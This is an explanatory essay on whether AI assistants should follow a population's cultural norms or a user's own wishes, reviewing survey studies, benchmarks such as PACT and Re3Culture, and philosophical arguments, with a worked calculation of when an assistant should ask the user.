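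The limits of language are especially clear in the comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the measured difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

The survey's participants were volunteers, on average 70% of them students, and did not represent their countries. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its estimates, and students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples. The models also only estimated ratings and did not give advice.

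### Naming a country

Developers and users can tell a model which country to answer for. Luther and Brown (2025) tested this on eight models in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, using a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions, such as how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. The answers yield scores on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

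Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times as "an average person" and 50 times as an average person from each of six countries. Luther and Brown added up the differences between each model's scores and each country's real scores on the six dimensions. The table gives the totals for all eight models. A lower total means a closer match.

| Country | No country named | Country named | Change in distance |
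|---|---:|---:|---:|
| India | 1,276 | 991 | −22% |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 | −19% |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 | −17% |
| United States | 1,028 | 892 | −13% |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 | +4% |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 | +14% |

Naming the country brought the models closer to four of the six countries, though they remained far from Japan and China. They moved slightly away from Iran and clearly away from France. Every model that answered as a French person ended up nearer to the real United States than to the real France. A possible reason is that models seem to handle large, well-known contrasts, especially over religion, better than subtle ones between similar countries. Wedgwood and colleagues' models improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States.

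The totals also hide some large changes in individual scores. When GPT-5 answered as a Japanese person, its individualism score fell from 78 to −4, on a scale with its midpoint at 50, yet its overall distance from Japan hardly changed, from 255 to 253. Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six countries. Eriksson and colleagues found that models make societies seem too alike, whereas a model playing a national character may exaggerate the differences. An assistant could make either mistake, depending on how someone asks.

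Wedgwood and colleagues compared several prompt wordings. When the prompt began "I am from [country]," GPT-5.4's answers moved only 0.007 closer to local opinion. When the prompt asked how someone from that country would answer, they moved 0.073 closer. Gemini and Qwen also came closer with the second wording, but for Claude the wording made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 evidently had information about these countries that it did not use when a user only said where she was from. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a user who names her country has not asked for the average opinion there.

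Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested ten models in 11 languages and found that naming a country in the prompt brought answers closer to local values than switching language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), software searched for more effective prompt wording, which brought an open OpenAI model's answers closer to the values of many African, Asian and Latin American countries. Developers can therefore partly correct the default, but they need to test the correction for each country, as the French result shows.

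### Why the default looks American

When no country was named, five of the eight models Luther and Brown tested came closest to the United States. Two of the five were from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and both were further from China than from any of the other five countries. Luther and Brown conclude that the training data, not the developer's nationality, sets the default. The DeepSeek results are evidence against nationality as the explanation, but Luther and Brown did not compare the models before and after preference tuning, so they cannot tell how much of the default came from web text and how much from later training.

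"American" is also only a rough description. The test compared models with just six countries, so a model whose answers were closest to Dutch or German ones could still have come out as American. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came out nearest to Iran, which shows that being nearest to one of six countries can mean little. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared more countries and found that models' default answers stayed close to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. In Pourdavood's test, Claude was closest to Germany.

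Eriksson and colleagues found that when no society was named, their four models' answers resembled the models' own estimates for Americans more than what Americans said in the survey. The researchers had the models rate the 150 everyday scenarios without naming a society, then compared these ratings with the same models' estimates for each of the 90 societies. The closest match was the United States for three models and Australia for Claude, with the United States second. When the ratings were compared with the actual survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th.

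### Recognising a cue without using it

Some failures to adapt don't involve contested values. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) studied currencies and units of measurement, which a country fixes by convention. They wrote conversations with hints about where the user lived, such as a French telephone number or a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. The user then asked about a picture, for example what temperature it showed, and the researchers checked whether the model answered in the right unit.

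With one hint, the best models of each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as hints were added. When Miao and colleagues instructed the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger ones chose the right units nearly as often as they identified the right country. Most of the models tested were fairly small open ones, and the only closed one was a light version of Gemini, so the strongest assistants may do better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have information about both the user's country and its conventions but fail to combine it.

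Assistants may therefore treat people differently depending on their language without anyone intending it, and may fail to adapt even when a user says where she is or asks for local advice. The woman with the Monday meeting could run into both problems. If she wrote in Arabic instead of English, Claude might be gentler about her plan to speak up, though it would know no more about her office. If she named her city and asked how people there take public criticism, Claude might understate the local norm or exaggerate it into a stereotype, and she could not tell which from the reply alone.

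## What are the reasons for and against following a population's norms?

Assistants' default answers resemble those of people in a few Western countries, while people in much of the world would answer differently. This disagreement does not show whether an assistant should follow local norms. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) appeals to philosophers' distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do and believe cannot by itself show how anyone ought to act, because people can be mistaken. Both the colleagues who expect a private word about the sales figures and the annotators who liked plain speaking could be mistaken.

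One common argument for following a population's norms is that "right" only means "right for a given society", so outsiders do wrong when they interfere. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected in *Morality* (1972) that this conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society, which the premise rules out. If right and wrong depended only on a society's own norms, a company whose society approved of exporting its standards would do nothing wrong by exporting them.

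Disagreement over customs can also hide agreement about values. People in two cities may care equally about accurate figures and a colleague's dignity, and disagree about public correction only because it humiliates people in one city and hardly bothers them in the other. In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) agrees with the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu that cultures share some things, including a due concern for others. An argument for deference must therefore explain why local norms deserve weight, and its defenders offer several reasons.

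### Who should decide, and who knows what works

If people should govern their own affairs, and a default chosen far away steers those affairs without their consent, then an assistant should let the norms of the people it serves replace its default. Gabriel holds a version of this view. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They compare annotators to jurors, who apply rules that somebody else wrote, and say that the company that writes the rules holds the power. They would give much of that power to the communities that use the assistant.

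But "people" can mean each person or the group. Self-government gives the woman with the Monday meeting, not her neighbours, a claim to decide how she behaves at work. An assistant that followed the city's norm against her wishes would still let other people decide for her, even if they lived closer to her than the people who trained it. Advice is also weaker than a command, since she can ignore it or ask the assistant for a different approach, but she can do so only if she notices that the advice rests on an assumption she doesn't share.

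A separate argument is that local people know what works. Customs that have lasted may contain knowledge that nobody can put into words and that a developer on another continent lacks, so they deserve some trust even when the reasons for them are unclear. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a group that avoids poisonous plants because it regards them as sacred. The practice keeps people alive even though the explanation is false. Similarly, correcting people in private may work better in the user's office because people who have lost face start hiding their mistakes, even if nobody there has worked this out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite the economist Friedrich Hayek in a related argument that a single AI system trying to satisfy everybody's preferences would probably be much less efficient than many separate systems, because it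 would have so much to find out and coordinate.

However, a custom can last without being useful. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the way norms arise does little to constrain their content, and that norms need not be fair or efficient. A custom may also have worked well for the group but badly for some of its members. Even a wise custom doesn't help if the assistant gets it wrong, as the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested often did. The argument from local knowledge therefore supports asking the user about her office more than it supports acting on what the model believes about her city.

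### Does one default make cultures more alike?

If an assistant makes similar suggestions in many countries and people adopt them, ways of writing and thinking that now differ may converge. If this variety is worth keeping, developers have a reason to let assistants adapt to local norms. Mwesigwa calls this convergence "softmaxing" culture, after the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities and favours the highest. Preference tuning can have the same effect when it turns a modest majority among annotators into nearly uniform advice.

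Experiments support the first premise. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about culturally specific topics, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved the Americans more effort. The Indian participants still accepted more of the suggestions (25%, against 19% for the Americans), even though the suggestions suited them less well.

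In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the coworker case. They recruited 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a boss in their own language: one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could click a button for an AI draft and then edit or ignore it. The draft was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness per 100 words in each final email.

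Without AI, the Japanese participants wrote less directly than the Americans. AI drafts moved both groups' writing towards the style of the draft, with direct drafts changing the Japanese emails most and indirect drafts changing the American emails most. An assistant with Japanese manners would therefore pose the same problem for Americans as an American one does for the Japanese.

Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most in style, so everyday drafts may have smaller effects. When they prompted GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Japanese, all three wrote noticeably less direct drafts than in English, so the products already partly adapt. Everyone also wrote without AI first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the change from the first email to the later ones, but not the difference between the two kinds of draft, because the researchers varied the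 order of the drafts.

Participants in these experiments wrote only a few pieces, but a claim about cultures needs evidence spanning years, which is harder to trust. Many studies convert each text into a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning, then calculate the lists' average similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit to various lengths. On one such measure, the average similarity of the same comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. They then examined 575,000 answers on the question site Stack Exchange, where technical answers seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT appeared. When they replaced each answer with a random one of the same length, the apparent convergence was just as large. This problem mainly affects studies that follow texts over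 time or compare texts of unequal length. It does not affect the email experiment, which counted phrases.

Convergence is also hard for users to resist, because each of them may gain from it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, describes an earlier experiment in which a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar, and another in which people who used a model felt more productive while their ideas converged.

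But following each population's norms might not preserve variety. An assistant that gave every Japanese user an indirect draft would keep Japanese writing different from American writing, but could make Japanese writers more like one another. Sakai and colleagues found that indirect drafts made Japanese writers' emails somewhat more indirect than the ones they wrote on their own. Mwesigwa warns that fixing a culture in a definition or a dataset risks stereotyping the people in it. The evidence on homogenization is therefore a good argument against a single worldwide style, but a weaker argument for a single style per country.

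### Why keeping the default is also a choice

A developer can't avoid all this by leaving the default alone, because an assistant that answers a question about conduct has to take some position, and any position will suit some people's values better than others'. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an assistant's sense of what is appropriate is always a design choice. They are also sceptical of enforced neutrality. They know of no evidence that neutral answers reduce political polarization among users, and they note that such answers hinder informed people who want to explore a sensitive subject.

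The argument shows that developers need to justify the default, but it isn't a reason to prefer the local norm, because following that norm also takes a side. A developer cannot defend the advice to speak up on Monday by saying that the assistant merely declined to take a position on the user's culture.

### Facts, other people and human rights

The clearest limit on deference concerns matters of fact, because users rely on an assistant for true claims and no norm can make a false claim true. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, doubt that the line between fact and opinion is so sharp. They argue that what people accept as fact depends on norms about evidence, which also vary. Some communities trust repeatable tests, while others trust sacred texts or the judgement of elders. This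 is a good reason for an assistant to explain its evidence in terms the user can follow, but not to report different sales figures in different cities. The paper itself distinguishes disputes that better information might settle from those between incompatible values.

The main reason to let users live by their own norms is that their lives are theirs, so it doesn't apply when following those norms affects someone else. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm another person. He adds that people have preferences about how others should behave, for example in their private sexual lives, and that a system that simply counted these preferences would restrict other people's freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant promotes its user's interests only within limits that protect everyone else.

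But people disagree about what counts as harm, and it depends partly on local norms. Correcting a man in front of his team may embarrass him for a minute in one office and damage his standing for years in another. An assistant that applied the harm principle without knowing the local norm would misjudge the harm. The principle works better for the client who is about to sign a contract based on the wrong figures, because the financial loss doesn't depend on local norms about correcting people.

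Human rights could supply a minimum standard that no local norm may override. The argument rests on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for human rights. If so, an assistant could respect those rights everywhere without forcing one culture's morality on another. He thinks technology may need such constraints even against practices that a society widely supports, if those practices are oppressive or harmful to human life. AI companies also write their own limits into their rules.

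Gabriel acknowledges weaknesses in relying on human rights. Rights not to suffer violence have broad support but don't address most questions users ask, while rights to goods such as education or health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an assistant. People may also agree on broader principles partly in words only. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on principles such as fairness and transparency, but large differences over what they meant, and hardly any participation from Africa, Central and South America or Central Asia. Human rights can rule out helping a family lock up a daughter, but they don't settle whether to correct a colleague in private.

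### Who speaks for the group?

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that respecting a group's customs can harm its less powerful members. Many customs give men control over women, especially at home, and the people who speak for a group are often those its customs favour, so deferring to the group gives them more power over everyone else. One of her examples was France, which quietly allowed immigrant men to bring in more than one wife during the 1980s. The wives later told reporters that they had barely tolerated polygamy in their countries of origin and found it unbearable in France. Okin concluded that a state should not grant a group special rights unless its women participate fully in the negotiations. She stressed including young women because older women often help enforce the customs.

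Okin's argument about legal rights also applies to an assistant that learns "the local norm" from whoever writes most about it, or from a partner organisation that claims to represent the community, even though an assistant's advice has no legal force. A survey average does not solve the problem, since men may support a rule that only women have to follow.

Her critics replied in a book of the same title in 1999. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged other traditions from the standpoint of a dominant culture and overlooked the women who were reforming them from within. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh thought it wrong to assume that women who reject Western feminism must be victims of false consciousness. These replies show that an outsider's default is a poor substitute for the views of the women concerned, but not that an assistant should follow the custom. Okin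 herself wanted much the same women consulted.

Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, had proposed a different safeguard, which was to let groups live as they please so long as their members are free to leave. Okin answered in 2002 that the members with the most reason to leave, such as girls whose families take them out of school and marry them off early, are often the least able to. An assistant can affect a member's chance of leaving, because it can tell her in private what her options are.

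The problem also exists in the cultures that supply the defaults. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for thankless tasks at work, to be asked to do them, and to agree. If an assistant told an American woman that a good colleague would take the meeting minutes again, it would be following a norm that burdens women, and its annotators might not notice.

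### When people want what they have learned to expect

The last objection to deference is that satisfying a preference can perpetuate the injustice that produced it. Users' wishes normally count because people are good judges of what they want from life, but someone may want little because she has never had a chance of more. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences.

*Sour Grapes* (Jon Elster, 1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes wishes by how they arose. The fox's taste changes without his noticing, to spare him frustration, whereas a person may also deliberately decide to want less. Both processes can produce the same wish, and an assistant that reads only the request will rarely be able to tell which one did.

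The economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, pointed out that a person with few opportunities and little hope may accept conditions that a more fortunate person would not. Gabriel warns that an AI system that relied on such preferences would act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a woman in southern India who carried bricks for decades while men moved on to better-paid work. The woman did not protest because she saw this as the way things were.

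Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that acting on what a user would want if she knew more helps when her wish rests on ignorance, but not when her values have really changed under pressure. In that case her earlier and later wishes may be equally well informed, so someone would have to judge which of them counts. An assistant that made this judgement for its users would be treating them as children.

Uma Narayan developed this worry in *Minds of Their Own* (2002). She described women in a secluded Muslim community in Delhi who disliked some things about veiling and valued others, and who weighed what they would gain by defying the practice against what they would lose. They had neither been fooled into veiling nor simply forced into it. Most people make choices like this under pressures they did not choose, including people who answer emails at midnight to please an American employer, so it would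 be unfair to suspect only the preferences of women in poor countries.

Nussbaum's answer was to protect people's options instead of overriding their choices. A person who has food may decide to fast, and nobody should stop her, but her situation differs from that of someone who is starving. This suggests that an assistant should make sure the user knows her alternatives and then help with the one she picks. Even that can be intrusive if the assistant keeps raising alternatives she has rejected.

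### Three middle positions

Gabriel, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and Leibo and colleagues all reject both a single correct morality for AI and simple obedience to whatever people want, but they disagree about what to use instead.

Gabriel looks for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about how to live. He considers human rights, voting and other ways to combine individual views, and Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Behind the veil, people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and, somewhat more tentatively, that they would want room for human control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off.

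In the coworker case, people behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether they were the user, the man with the wrong figures or the client, nor whether they valued frankness or harmony. They would probably reject both a rule that applied either city's manners everywhere and one that let an assistant hide the local custom or the risk to the client. By this reasoning, the assistant should describe both courses of action and their likely effects, and leave the choice to the user. But Gabriel's method is designed for choosing general principles, and is little help in wording a particular reply.

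Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should aim at the standards of an AI's role instead of people's preferences. They point out that annotators usually judge whether a response meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, and seldom say what they want for their own lives, so their ratings are evidence about that standard. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, admits that some choices are hard, respects the values behind a request, and considers other people. The people affected should negotiate the details, or developers should work out what those people would agree to if they negotiated. Other systems would have other standards, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car.

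On this account, a good assistant does not apply a preference from one context to another without good reason. The user said she values frankness, but she may not have meant in front of the whole team. The assistant should ask what she hopes to achieve on Monday, tell her how colleagues might react, and help her with either course. This is the most usable of the three accounts for an assistant that knows little about its user. Its weakness is that some cultures rank respect for individual choice below duty to family or elders, so people may not agree on what a good assistant is.

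In Leibo and colleagues' theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a norm exists where a widely shared convention of approval or disapproval encourages some behaviour. What is appropriate differs between a comedy club and a kindergarten, and between one culture and another. They expect a single standard for every situation to produce bland answers that please nobody. They propose that communities adapt their own assistants from a common base model, while its provider remains responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards.

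Leibo and colleagues would treat the user's private conversation with the assistant differently from her message to the team. In private, adapting to her alone raises few problems, so the assistant can be as blunt as she likes. When it writes to other people, what is appropriate depends on that group's norms, so the draft should normally be indirect. Leibo and colleagues also recognise that people sometimes break a norm to weaken it, as Rosa Parks did. If the user wants to change how her office handles mistakes, she may have a good reason to act inappropriately, but the theory can't determine whether she should.

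Leibo and colleagues leave this gap deliberately. They write that appropriate does not mean morally good, and mention slavery as a practice people once considered appropriate. The 2025 paper responds to the charge of relativism by arguing that rejecting a single moral truth does not mean "anything goes", because societies with deep disagreements still depend on fair procedures and on condemning certain extreme acts. It defends these as tools that let people live together. But tools for keeping the peace can also keep an unfair arrangement in place, and Okin's worry applies when the people it disadvantages are too weak to threaten the peace.

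### A family that expects a woman to give up her job

The differences matter more in a harder case. A woman tells an assistant that her husband's family expects her to leave her job now that she has a child. She says she always knew this would happen, and asks for help with a resignation letter. Her wish agrees with the local norm, so an assistant that deferred to either would write the letter and say nothing else. She may want to be at home with her child, but she may also have stopped imagining anything different when she was twelve.

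Under Gabriel's approach, the family's expectation does not settle the matter, even if most of the country shares it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to work and to choose one's employment freely, which protects a woman whether she leaves her job or keeps it. The assistant can therefore write the letter. It should not tell her that she has no choice, or leave out her legal rights if she asks about them. People behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be religious traditionalists, would probably object to an assistant that urged every mother to keep her job.

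Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant would write the letter and also mention once, without being asked, what a person in this position might want to know before sending it: whether her employer offers leave or shorter hours, and what she would live on if the marriage ended. It would not guess at how she came to want this, and if she replied that she had considered all that, it would stop. This seems the best of the three answers for a general assistant, because the information takes her only a few seconds to read and could matter a great deal if she hasn't made up her mind.

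Leibo and colleagues think the answer depends on where she is asking. An assistant adapted by a religious community for its members might congratulate her, while an employment advice service's assistant would start with her rights. Both responses could be appropriate in their setting. Whether the community's assistant may avoid telling her that she could take unpaid leave depends on what counts as a fundamental safeguard, a line that Leibo and colleagues say will be very difficult to draw. It also depends on whether women like her had any part in adapting the assistant.

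If she adds that her husband takes her wages, or that she is afraid of what will happen if she refuses, her request is much weaker evidence of what she wants. The assistant has reason to ask whether she is safe before it writes anything to her employer, since the job may be her only source of income if she leaves him.

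## When a group's norm and a user's own wish conflict, which should count?

The woman who asked for a resignation letter wanted what her husband's family expected, but the woman with the Monday meeting values frankness while her colleagues expect to be corrected in private. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) opens with almost the same case as the second, in which a user who prefers honesty wonders whether to correct a coworker in public. The paper introduces PACT, a large test of whether language models' answers favor the user's preference or the group's norm.

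### What models choose

Each PACT item describes a social situation between an actor, who has to decide how to behave, and a receiver, who lives in the country whose norm applies. Borah and colleagues took the norms from two existing collections, the larger of which covers 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal preference that conflicts with each norm. At a meal in India, for example, the custom is to wait for the host, but the actor would rather start while the food is hot. The model being tested has to choose between following the cultural norm and allowing the preference.

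Every situation comes in three versions. In the first, the actor wants to break the norm and the receiver wants it kept, as in the Monday meeting. In the second, the actor would keep the norm but the receiver would rather drop it. In the third, both would rather drop it. Borah and colleagues also varied the actor's country and both people's ages and genders, which gave 318,720 items before counting the three versions.

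The six main models differed widely. On items from the larger collection, Llama allowed the preference 34% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini 28%, DeepSeek 24%, Qwen 13%, OLMo 3% and Mistral less than 1%. On items from the smaller one, DeepSeek fell to 2% and OLMo rose to 21%, so how often a model allows the preference depends partly on how the collection presents its norms.

Most models favored the preference more often when both people shared it, but even then they often favored the norm. In a smaller test, larger models favored the preference 26% of the time when both people held it, 9% when only the receiver did, and 2% when only the actor did. The strength of the preference made little difference. Across the models, preferences about matters such as health, safety or privacy were favored 23.5% of the time, and preferences for minor convenience 24.4%.

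Borah and colleagues found that country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%. The models gave slightly more leeway to younger people and to women. Llama allowed preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. A Pakistani who wants to break with a custom might therefore get less support than an Australian would. However, the gap does not prove that the models treat the same wish differently, because the items also differ between countries, and a norm about religious ritual is harder to set aside than one about tipping.

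PACT is a poor guide to what a leading assistant would tell a user. Five of the six main models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the sixth is a reduced version of a larger one. The items describe two strangers, and no user asks for help. The choice is also binary, so a model can't give the most natural reply, which is to explain what the host expects and let the guest decide.

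### What people choose

Borah and colleagues then put 63 of the situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do in the actor's place and what most people would consider appropriate, giving 4,098 judgements. The country in the scenario was the best predictor of whether people followed the norm. Age and gender had no significant effect.

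People's own choices did not always match what they thought was appropriate. Brazilians allowed the preference in 42% of answers about themselves, but in only 30% of answers about what was appropriate. South Africans and Americans allowed it less often for themselves than they judged appropriate, so some of them would keep a custom they didn't think anyone required. Even with perfect information about a group's norm, an assistant could still be wrong about what a member of the group wanted to do.

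Participants agreed least about their own country. About 80% chose the more popular answer when the scenario came from their own country, compared with 88% to 91% when it came from another. They were also less willing to follow the norm at home (66%) than in distant countries (79%). Borah and colleagues suggest that people see familiar customs as negotiable, while outsiders rely on a simpler picture. Group size could explain part of the difference, because majorities look larger in small groups. Three people choosing between two answers, for example, can't split more evenly than two to one. But if the pattern is real, an assistant that learned a country's customs from foreigners' accounts would describe them as stricter than residents would.

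The models often chose the same answer as the majority of people, but were poor at predicting which situations people disagreed about. Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people of various ages, genders and countries, and checked whether its answers varied more in the situations where human answers varied more. The highest correlation between model and human variation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. In one scenario, a friend waves someone to the front of the queue at a Brazilian market. At least 83% of the human answers favoured waiting in line, compared with no more than 20% of the models' answers.

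Giving the models personas brought OLMo and Qwen closer to the rates at which people followed the norm, but moved DeepSeek further away. A developer therefore cannot assume that telling an assistant to answer as a young woman from India will make it better at judging what such women want.

### Values on paper and values in use

If a country is a weak guide to a person's wishes, a developer might ask each user to fill in a questionnaire about values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested how much such a questionnaire reveals. For their dataset, Re3Culture, they recruited over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed two standard questionnaires, then picked realistic questions they considered important and distinctive in their own culture. For each question, they ranked the relevant values and wrote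 an answer, once for themselves and once as they thought their community would expect.

One of the questionnaires measures ten basic values, including conformity and self-direction. Yao and colleagues tested whether a participant's scores predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because an AI model translated the participants' own lists of values into the questionnaire's ten, and any errors it made would have pulled the result towards 50%.

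The link is weak mainly because people's priorities change with the subject. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.20 against 0.15). In questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.36 against 0.12). So even if a questionnaire shows that a user cares about both, an assistant can't tell from it which one the user will put first in a particular situation. Rankings were most alike when two people shared a culture and were dealing with the same topic, so information about a group is more useful when it concerns the kind of situation the user is in.

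On the ten-value questionnaire, groups of different ages, genders, regions or ethnicities within the same culture differed by an average of 0.306, almost as much as the average gap of 0.354 between cultures. The four cultures are all Asian, and three share a Confucian heritage, so a comparison with Brazil or Nigeria might show a larger gap between cultures. Yao and colleagues also found that AI models imitating members of these communities came closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants wanted for themselves.

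Users seem to want assistants that understand their culture. In a survey that Yao and colleagues ran in the same four countries, more than 80% of respondents called cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary", and most said better alignment would make them more willing to use AI for questions involving values. Respondents who avoided AI for such questions listed lack of personal context, unreliability and mismatched values among their reasons. However, asking people whether cultural alignment is necessary invites them to agree, and the reported results do not cover what users want when they disagree with their culture.

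### The group as a starting estimate

Yao and colleagues propose treating information about a community as a "revisable prior", a starting estimate for when an assistant knows little about a user. That estimate should not override the values the user expresses. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work.

Suppose 70% of people in the user's city would want indirect advice about the meeting and 30% would want direct advice. Suppose also that the wrong kind of advice causes a user 1 unit of trouble, and being asked which kind she wants causes 0.2 units. If the assistant knows only her city, following the group and giving indirect advice causes 0.3 units of trouble on average, because 30% of users would want direct advice. Giving direct advice causes 0.7 units on average. Asking is the best choice because it causes only 0.2.

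In general, if p is the probability that she wants indirect advice, c the cost of a mismatch and q the cost of a question, the expected costs are

indirect advice: (1 − p) × c

direct advice: p × c

asking: q.

Now suppose she says something that is 20 times as likely to come from someone who wants direct advice as from someone who wants indirect advice. By Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the odds that she wants direct advice, 30 to 70, by 20. The new odds are 600 to 70, so the probability that she wants indirect advice falls to 70/670, or about 10%. Direct advice now has an expected loss of about 0.10, which is less than the loss from asking.

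The table shows how the answer changes with the numbers. The first two rows are the cases above, and each of the others changes one assumption from the second row.

| What the assistant knows or assumes | Chance she wants indirect advice | Cost of indirect advice | Cost of direct advice | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Only that 70% of the group want indirect advice | 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Ask |
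| Her remark is 20 times likelier from people who want directness | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Direct |
| Her remark is only 3 times likelier from them | 44% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.20 | Ask |
| A mismatch costs 5 | 10% | 4.48 | 0.52 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 99% of the group want indirect advice | 83% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Indirect |

The third row is probably closest to the actual conversation. The user's general liking for frankness is some evidence of what they want on Monday, but not enough for the assistant to act on without asking.

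The stakes are higher in the fourth row, perhaps because she could lose the job over a public quarrel, so even a 10% chance of being wrong justifies asking. The table is also based on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, which is often untrue. If she talks to the man privately and nothing changes, she can still speak up at the next meeting, but she cannot take back a public correction. An assistant that cannot ask should prefer to risk the mistake that the user can undo.

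A starting estimate also puts a heavier burden on people who differ from their group. With the numbers in the first row, a user who wants indirect advice gets it without being asked once she gives evidence that is 1.7 times as likely to come from someone who shares her preference as from someone who doesn't. For a user who wants direct advice, the evidence has to be more than nine times as likely. If 90% of the group wanted indirect advice, the assistant would follow the group without asking. The average loss would be 0.1, but all of it would fall on the 10% who wanted direct advice.

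### When the estimate is wrong

The last row of the table shows the main danger. The user has given the same strong evidence as in the second row, but the assistant started out so sure of her culture that it follows the group's norm without asking her. If the true share is 70%, it has overruled her because of a stereotype.

The harm comes from a biased or overconfident estimate of the share of people who want indirectness, not from ordinary uncertainty about it. If the assistant thinks the share is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the average is still 70%, and the best first move is the same. But suppose a model estimates that 90% of people in the city want indirectness, and such estimates are right only half the time and otherwise no better than a coin toss. The assistant should then use 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%, and ask the user.

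Two studies support discounting models' estimates in this way. In the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found only weak correlations between models' estimates and the real differences between societies. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) tests a language model's first guesses about what users want, such as how much they would pay for something, on seven datasets. The guesses were about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 users. But most of their value came from the model's knowledge of the task rather than of the individual, and the model's stated uncertainty was far too small. A small local survey would soon be more useful than a model's estimate for that place.

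### When the same question comes up again

If the user will ask for help with ten similar messages and her preference is stable, asking her once settles all ten for a loss of 0.2. Acting on the 10% estimate each time would bring a total loss of about 1, so asking is worthwhile even when the assistant is already fairly sure. But if the assistant forgets her answer, or the situations differ too much for it to carry over, asking ten times brings a loss of 2, and acting on the estimate is better. Re3Culture suggests that answers carry over less than one might hope, since people's priorities changed with the topic.

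Each further question may also irritate the user more. If the loss from asking a third question in a conversation is 0.4, following the group is better, with a loss of 0.3, even when the assistant has no evidence about the individual. Misunderstandings also make asking less useful. If the assistant misreads one answer in ten, the loss from asking rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which is no better than following the group.

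In conversation, the assistant can often avoid choosing by briefly giving both kinds of advice. If the extra reading reduces the benefit to the user by 0.1, this is better than asking the user.
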